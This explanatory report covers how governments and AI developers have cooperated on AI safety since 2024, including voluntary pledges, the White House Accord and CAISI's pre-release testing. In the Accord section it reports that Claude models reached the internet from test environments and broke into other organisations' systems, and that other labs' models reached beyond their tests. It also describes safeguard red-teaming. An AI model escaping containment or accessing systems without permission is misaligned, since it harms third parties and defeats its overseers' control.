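# How governments and AI developers have worked together on AI safety since 2024

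## What joint AI safety arrangements are and how to judge them

A joint AI safety arrangement is an agreement or rule under which a government and the companies that build the most capable AI models work together to find and reduce the models' dangers. Governments became involved mainly because of national security. They worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that a system might escape its operators' control. Since 2024 such arrangements have multiplied in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and parts of Asia. They range from brief written promises to legal requirements backed by fines.

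A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering out dangerous questions and answers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

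### Why each side needs the other

Developers have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body set up to test advanced models, said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) points out that until recently governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. Belfield estimates that five to ten companies matter, and thinks no academic group or start-up could raise the money to join them. A government therefore cannot get the same knowledge from a university laboratory.

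Governments classify information that bears directly on the tests. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help a weapons programme, for example, a tester has to know what works. The UK paper, which argued for a new government body, concluded that only governments could run evaluations touching national security. "Only" is a little strong, since a developer can hire former weapons scientists, although they could not bring the classified files with them.

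Developers also need help protecting their models from theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, has in effect stolen the model. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security against theft. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company met even the third level, which would probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. He expected that companies wanting protection against hostile states would have to turn to their governments' intelligence agencies.

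Governments also have legal power. A legislature can bind careful and careless developers alike, which no developer can do to its rivals. Because competition law limits what firms may tell one another, the UK paper proposed the institute as a trusted go-between. Unlike a company, a government can also claim to decide on the public's behalf how much risk people should bear.

The bargain between governments and AI developers is still unequal. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, earlier public-private partnerships formed where the government was the main developer of a technology and could build in security requirements from the start. With frontier AI, a few private companies had the capability first, and officials got involved later and often had to ask for cooperation.

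### From promise to statute

The loosest form is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company makes to a government and that no law directly enforces. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised US safety bodies that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. A carmaker that missed the date faced embarrassment but no fine.

A contract commits its signatories to specific obligations but binds no one else. For example, a city that pays a caterer for school meals can require kitchen inspections in the contract and stop paying if the caterer refuses them. The nearest equivalents in AI are purchasing contracts and signed agreements that let government testers examine developers' models, although some of these testing agreements are memoranda that neither side could enforce in court.

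Under co-regulation, a law sets the duty, and companies, officials and outside experts jointly write the detailed rules for meeting it. European toy safety works roughly this way. The law requires toys to be safe, and standards committees of manufacturers and other experts work out how to test for loose parts or flammable fabric.

A statute leaves the least to the company's discretion. US law forbids carmakers from selling a model that fails federal crash standards, and the regulator buys cars, crashes them and can order a recall. Companies can still influence a statute, but they do so before it passes and while officials work out the details.

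### The position in early 2024

The first sizeable arrangements were voluntary pledges. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

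That action was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). The reporting section gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) nonetheless counts the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

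Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes at almost the same time. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the support of leading AI companies. The institute was "not a regulator" and took no responsibility for release decisions. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* announced its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024. The same month, the department assembled a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organisations around the institute. The department renamed the institute the Center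 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda rescinded in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

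### Five questions

The same five questions apply to a promise and to a statute:

1. Who joined?
2. How precise is the duty?
3. Who checks it?
4. What conduct changed?
5. Did it last under pressure?

If five developers promise a government to "test models for serious risks" but a sixth, with the weakest safeguards, does not join them, anyone with bad intentions can use the sixth developer's model. The promise may then have moved the risk without reducing it much. A long list of signatories can also be misleading. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that some of the 2023 signatories had promised to guard model weights although they largely did not develop models.

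The invented promise does not specify which models the developers will test, for which risks, when, or what they will do about a bad result. A company could keep it by asking its model ten questions about poisons the week after release. A precise version would require each developer to test whether every new flagship model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, give the results to a named agency thirty days before release, and withhold the model if it scored above a stated limit.

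Small differences in wording can change which models a commitment covers. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company whose next model equalled the best existing one had no obligations for it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept a commitment. When two members of Wang's team independently judged whether companies had met each part of the 2023 commitments, they agreed in 363 of 480 cases, and the team named ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreement. Safety frameworks have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for information sharing because its framework relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

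The five companies in the example might simply assess themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a stricter test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that somebody be able to see the conduct, demand a justification for it, and impose a consequence. The US Food and Drug Administration does all three for medical devices, with reviews before sale, public advisory committees and recalls. Rost finds none of the three in developers' voluntary commitments. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost stresses, but the test is easy to apply.

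Suppose that a year later all five developers publish test results. If three of them already did so before they signed, the promise changed what at most two of them did. If one of the five then cuts its testing from six weeks to one after a rival announces a better model, the arrangement has failed when it was needed.

A more binding arrangement does not always last longer. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, since a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Nobody cancelled the 2023 commitments, but a promise is easy to leave in place if no one is checking it. An arrangement's survival is therefore worth noting only where keeping it has required someone to give something up.

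### Why changed conduct is hard to prove

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, as the 2023 commitments show. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies (Apple had joined in 2024) on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. That figure measures how much of the promised conduct the companies had publicly documented, but not how much the commitments had changed what they did.

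Companies might have done what they promised even without the commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, as promised, but Wang and colleagues remark that the market clearly rewards this, since companies advertise what their products can do. Some promises required nothing of the companies that made them. Most signatories got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produced either. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the eight that followed, and the researchers suspect this is because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

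Secrecy, by contrast, can make a company's safety work look weaker than it is. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company got a zero whenever the team found no adequate public document, so the indicator could not distinguish companies with weak security from any that had good security and sound reasons not to describe it. The same problem arises when a developer shares results confidentially with a government, and the developer may not be free to publish them on its own.

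There is also no control group of similar companies that did not sign. By late 2023 nearly every leading US developer had signed, and the companies that had not signed differed from them in size, country or business. Much else changed in the same months, including public attention after ChatGPT, the executive order and the approach of European legislation. Comparisons between types of arrangement have a related problem. In Rost's sample of six, voluntary commitments have the weakest institutions and also cover the most capable systems, and he accepts that his comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

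Some evidence is better than this. If an outside tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, there are few steps between the test and the fix, and both sides can confirm that one led to the other. Evidence is also stronger when a company starts doing something burdensome soon after a duty takes effect, particularly if it had refused before or does it only where the duty applies. A company's own statement that it has complied is weaker. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish what they did to meet a commitment, for instance six months after making it, partly to show whether they acted differently than they would have without it. The 2023 commitments did not require this, and that evidence probably can't be recovered now.

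### Capture and the opposite failure

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, uses a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Almost every joint arrangement would count as capture under that definition, because developers help shape nearly all of them. The term would then no longer distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

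Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes while arguing against a central AI regulator. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people work for companies with a stake in the answer. A company can also gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than an agency can absorb, although Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that public comments on US AI rules have this effect on their own.

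To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the public got a worse rule than it otherwise would have, and that the industry's influence was the reason. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule matching one group's preferences is not by itself proof of capture. For example, a testing requirement that large developers already meet suits them and burdens smaller rivals, but it may still protect the public.

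Officials who keep companies at a distance can also write rules that do not work, because they lack the companies' knowledge. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2023 order illustrates this risk. Belfield explains that officials would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until after training, so governments used computing power as a stand-in. He concedes that this approach would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. A company that reached the same capability with a tenth of the computing power could have fallen below the threshold and not had to report to the government, and its engineers would have known this before officials did.

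Closer contact with developers gives officials better information but also gives developers more chances to bend the rules in their favour. Hiring technical staff helps governments stay informed and resist that influence, which was much of the reason for founding the institutes. Hearing from experts with less money at stake also helps with both. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, universities, civil-society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did, after adjusting for comment length. But an agency cannot learn from published research what an unreleased model does. For that, it still needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access.

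## Voluntary pledges, from Seoul to the White House Accord

Voluntary pledges have become more specific since 2023, when companies made general promises to the White House to test their models and guard them against theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date. In September 2026, the heads of six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would examine their controls. The effect of these pledges depends largely on whether companies keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

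### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Wang and colleagues group the eight commitments under three aims: better risk management, more accountability, and enough openness for outsiders to follow what a company does. Four more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later.

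The companies mainly pledged to publish a safety framework for severe risks. In it, each company had to explain how it would assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It had to set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless safeguards reduced them. It also had to say which safeguards would keep a model below the thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models, and what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway. If no safeguards could keep a model below the thresholds, the companies promised not to develop or deploy it at all.

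Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives someone with a basic biology degree substantial help in making a weapon. The company tests each new model with questions such a person would need to answer. If the model does well, the company has to add filters and tighten access until the remaining risk is below the threshold, and if it can't, it has to stop. The 2023 White House commitments contained nothing as strict.

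The companies kept most of the discretion, however. Each one sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached them. A company can also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Under the commitments, no outside body was responsible for reading the frameworks or judging whether companies followed them.

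The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen had published something by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge did not prompt theirs. Naver published one in June 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the summit. The timing is fairly good evidence that the deadline prompted those last five, since it is hard to think of another reason for companies in three countries to publish the same kind of document almost at once.

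The tenth, xAI, released a draft that applied only to future models. It said it would finish the document within three months, missed that deadline, and published a final version in August 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, kept a list of published policies that included no framework from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. The commitments set no penalty for lateness.

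Without the Seoul summit, these documents would therefore probably not have existed, or would have appeared later. It is much harder to say whether they changed how companies trained or released models.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The most thorough attempt to check a set of pledges covers the earlier commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments, two to seven for each. They scored the 16 companies from each one's own policies, technical reports and rules for bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws), which they found by hand and then with a search tool built on a language model. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score.

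OpenAI came first with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only in July 2024 and had less time than the others to publish anything. The median was 50%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents. The study cannot separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of company size.

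The averages for the eight commitments differ widely:

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies made no such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All reported capabilities; far fewer reported safety tests |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
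| Sharing information | 53% | All belonged to a forum; only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No company but Palantir, whose score is in doubt, got full marks |

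The paper gives two average scores for the protection of model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17% in the text, where Palantir is one of eleven companies that scored zero, and 23% in the charts, where Palantir has full marks. Protection of model weights ranks last with either figure. Justified secrecy may explain some of those low scores, but it cannot explain the low scores for bug bounties, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to tell them that it will pay. The researchers were surprised to find so little information about them.

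Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed memoranda that gave CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, direct access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to the centre's consortium, but the team found no evidence that they passed non-public information to officials there. Joining required little of them and, on this evidence, had not led to much disclosure.

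Companies' own claims to have kept their promises were not reliable either. Meta thought it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues credited this under public reporting, but they counted information as shared only if it went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

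Only the commitment on public reporting obliged a company to publish anything, so a company may have met the other seven without the researchers seeing evidence of it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. Like the researchers, the magazine found less evidence on information sharing and outside reporting than on red-teaming. The similarity between the two findings is mildly reassuring, but both reviews relied on what companies chose to disclose.

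### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, and required protections for each level. Anthropic would pause if its models became more capable faster than it could put the protections in place. The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

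Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of its safety goals and "Risk Reports" on the dangers of its models.

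Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping the company's model training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. These are serious reasons. If the most cautious developer stops and the others do not, the most capable models come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the cautious developer loses much of its influence over rules and research.

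Critics replied that fixed limits serve a purpose that reports cannot. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft of the new policy and told TIME he worried that danger would rise in small steps, with no single moment setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause only when no rival is close does not apply when a rival is close behind, which is when a company feels the most pressure to cut corners.

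Before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on competitors, OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. It is debatable whether the new policies are consistent with that promise, and the signatories never appointed anyone to decide.

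Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause after 29 months. The withdrawal is strong evidence against relying on unilateral promises, since Anthropic had been the first company to make one and had scored second among the 16 companies in the White House study. Anthropic did at least announce the change, and anyone could compare the old text with the new one. A company with a vaguer framework could have changed course without revising its text.

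### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five chief executives, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence in general, and the Accord is not limited to systems that surpass humans. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

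Several companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and executives of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed, which is true only if Microsoft and Amazon are not counted as major labs. Both companies train their own models and had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

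The accord is about a page long without the signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four "layers of controls and audits".

**Internal controls.** Each company will keep track of its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends), both in training and in use. This covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies will also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording with disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got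 into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

The promise about hacking is the most demanding in the Accord because it concerns a result and not only a procedure. If a company's model breaks into a stranger's server, the company has broken the promise, whatever controls it had. The Accord's other promises are looser. It doesn't mention radiological or nuclear threats, which the 2023 commitments listed alongside chemical and biological ones, although its phrase "areas like" does not exclude them. More importantly, companies have to monitor their models' capabilities, but the Accord sets no level at which they must stop training or delay a release.

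**An internal checking team.** Each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. The 2023 commitments also used the word "empower", for trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to invent their own test for it. Their test was whether the company named such a team and gave it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Under the Accord, a team might count as empowered even if it can only write memos and cannot block a release.

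**An independent auditor or evaluator** will assess whether the same controls are "operating as intended". The companies promised red-teaming by outside experts in 2023, and at Seoul they promised to consider outside evaluations, but neither pledge included a regular outside check on their controls. The new audits would test only whether controls work as designed, so a weak filter could still pass. A later section covers how such audits work and how independent the auditors are.

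An **independent board committee**, made up of company directors, will receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from both kinds of auditor, and will make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can overrule a chief executive, which engineers usually cannot do. But the Accord does not define "independent", and the committee's power depends on who elects the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who defied him over a model could lose their seats.

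The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could make the four layers more precise over time. However, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns of antitrust risk, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### What the Accord lacks

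The Accord sets no penalty for breaking its commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump instead called the agreement "morally binding". According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but the text gives no date and includes no promise to support such a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

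Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, points out that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or agree on a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, test for different dangers and both report that their controls work, and nobody could tell from the reports which company was safer. The signatories also did not promise to publish these reports.

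The Accord also did not name an enforcer. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency best placed to act on a broken promise, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers and the FTC has used that law against firms that broke their own privacy policies. A case under the Accord would still be difficult, because the FTC would need to show that a specific claim was false, and phrases such as "robust internal controls" contain few specific claims.

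Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Zuckerberg said on the day that the Accord was a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". Both views can be right. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the Accord makes legislation more likely, by getting companies used to audits, or less likely, by giving Congress a reason to wait.

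### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

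The Force has 120 days to report to the president. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the period began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. At that meeting the members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks in three areas:

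- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The final report is to have a wider scope, covering civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches.

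The Force advises and coordinates, but it cannot compel a company to do anything. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Ferguson could in principle bring a case against a company, but he would be using the FTC's powers, not the Force's.

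The Force has nonetheless given the Accord an official who asks about progress, which it lacked when it was signed. Clayton told CNBC in October that the members had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as quoted in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. He has also pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve supervise risk management. Those bodies can inspect and punish firms, so the comparison describes an ambition more than the present arrangement.

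### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December 2026 members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates. SpaceX took xAI's place at the table, having bought the company earlier in the year. The broadcaster CNA gives the terms from the White House's statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
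- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, since in September a company could have put off hiring an auditor for years without breaking its word. After the end of December, an outsider will be able to ask whether the company has hired one and should get a yes or no answer.

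The timetable gives the companies four weeks from the meeting to hire an auditor, which favours firms they already know. The auditor must be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have no settled standards to audit against. A board committee that meets in January will review controls only weeks old, and the wording "will aim" allows a company to miss even that deadline. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

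A company can meet all of these dates without making any model safer. Better evidence will come later, for example if an auditor finds a weakness and the company delays a release to fix it, or if a board committee refuses a chief executive's request. The public may not hear about either, because the companies have not promised to disclose auditors' findings or committees' decisions.

### Seoul and the Accord compared

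The companies that signed at Seoul promised to stop in the worst case but did not arrange for anyone to check on them. The Accord's six signatories have arranged for checks, though the Accord itself does not commit them to stopping. All six have also made the Seoul commitments, so on paper they have made both promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed at Seoul in 2024, and Nvidia joined later. An audit of whether a company was keeping to its Seoul thresholds would fill the gap in both agreements, but the Accord does not require one.

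| Question | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined? | Sixteen companies from six countries, and four more later | Six US companies; Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign |
| How precise is the duty? | Publish a framework with thresholds by February 2025; each company chooses its own thresholds | Set up four layers of control, with dates added in December 2026; no thresholds and no common method |
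| Who checks it? | No appointed body; outside researchers read the published frameworks | An auditor that each company hires and a committee of its own board; the Force follows progress but has no power to compel |
| What conduct changed? | Seven of the original sixteen published their first framework after signing, most of them just before the deadline; effects on training and release are unclear | Unknown, since the first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
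| Did it last under pressure? | In part: the frameworks survive, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and OpenAI allowed for exceptions when rivals lower their standards | Untested |

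## Pre-release testing agreements between US developers and the Commerce Department

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examines new models before their public release, under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Its testers work for the government, unlike the auditors that companies hire under the Accord, and can call on specialists from the intelligence and health agencies. Five developers had agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Its testers have found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. CAISI has little money and no power over releases, and in June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

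### How an agreement works

Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding and is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The first two agreements gave CAISI access to "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST did not say which models count as major or how long before release access would begin.

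The developer first gives testers the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about what information it could provide, and a determined user might get past the refusals.

Some developers give government testers much more than a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of its filters, the design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the company's detailed rules on prohibited requests. The testers could also see the filters' scores, which would help them tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

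CAISI's engineers and scientists then run the tests. In 2024 they first tried each model on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected those faults and then ran the full set of tests. Since June 2025 CAISI has had instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

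Specialists from other agencies help CAISI test models. When CAISI tested OpenAI's o1, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from across government who give it regular feedback.

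In the hacking tests, the model works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run programs without reaching real targets. The current agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers could use secret files.

Finally, CAISI gives the developer its findings and may suggest improvements. CAISI does not pass or fail models and cannot block a release, so the developer decides what to do with the findings and suggestions. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

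The Commerce Department also has other powers over the same companies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing Politico, CAISI's director at the time was behind talks with Anthropic executives about restoring access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A developer might therefore hesitate to refuse CAISI access to a model, even though the agreement is voluntary.

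### From two agreements to five

NIST announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. It said they built on Executive Order 14110, but they outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked less than five months later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre CAISI on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation, pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for threats to national security. It would also examine rival countries' AI systems for weaknesses such as backdoors, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

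FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that CAISI's main role was more or less the same. That is fair as far as testing goes, but CAISI now also has to resist foreign regulation of American models, which is awkward for a body that looks for dangers in them.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the original two agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the original two were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The five companies include most of the leading American developers, but NIST did not name Meta or Amazon.

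CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not list them or explain what counted as one evaluation. The figure suggests that companies have used the agreements regularly, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were or how many led to changes.

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows Trump's September order on terminology.

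### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, CAISI and UK AISI published detailed test results for two models: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other. Both gave the companies their initial findings before the models came out.

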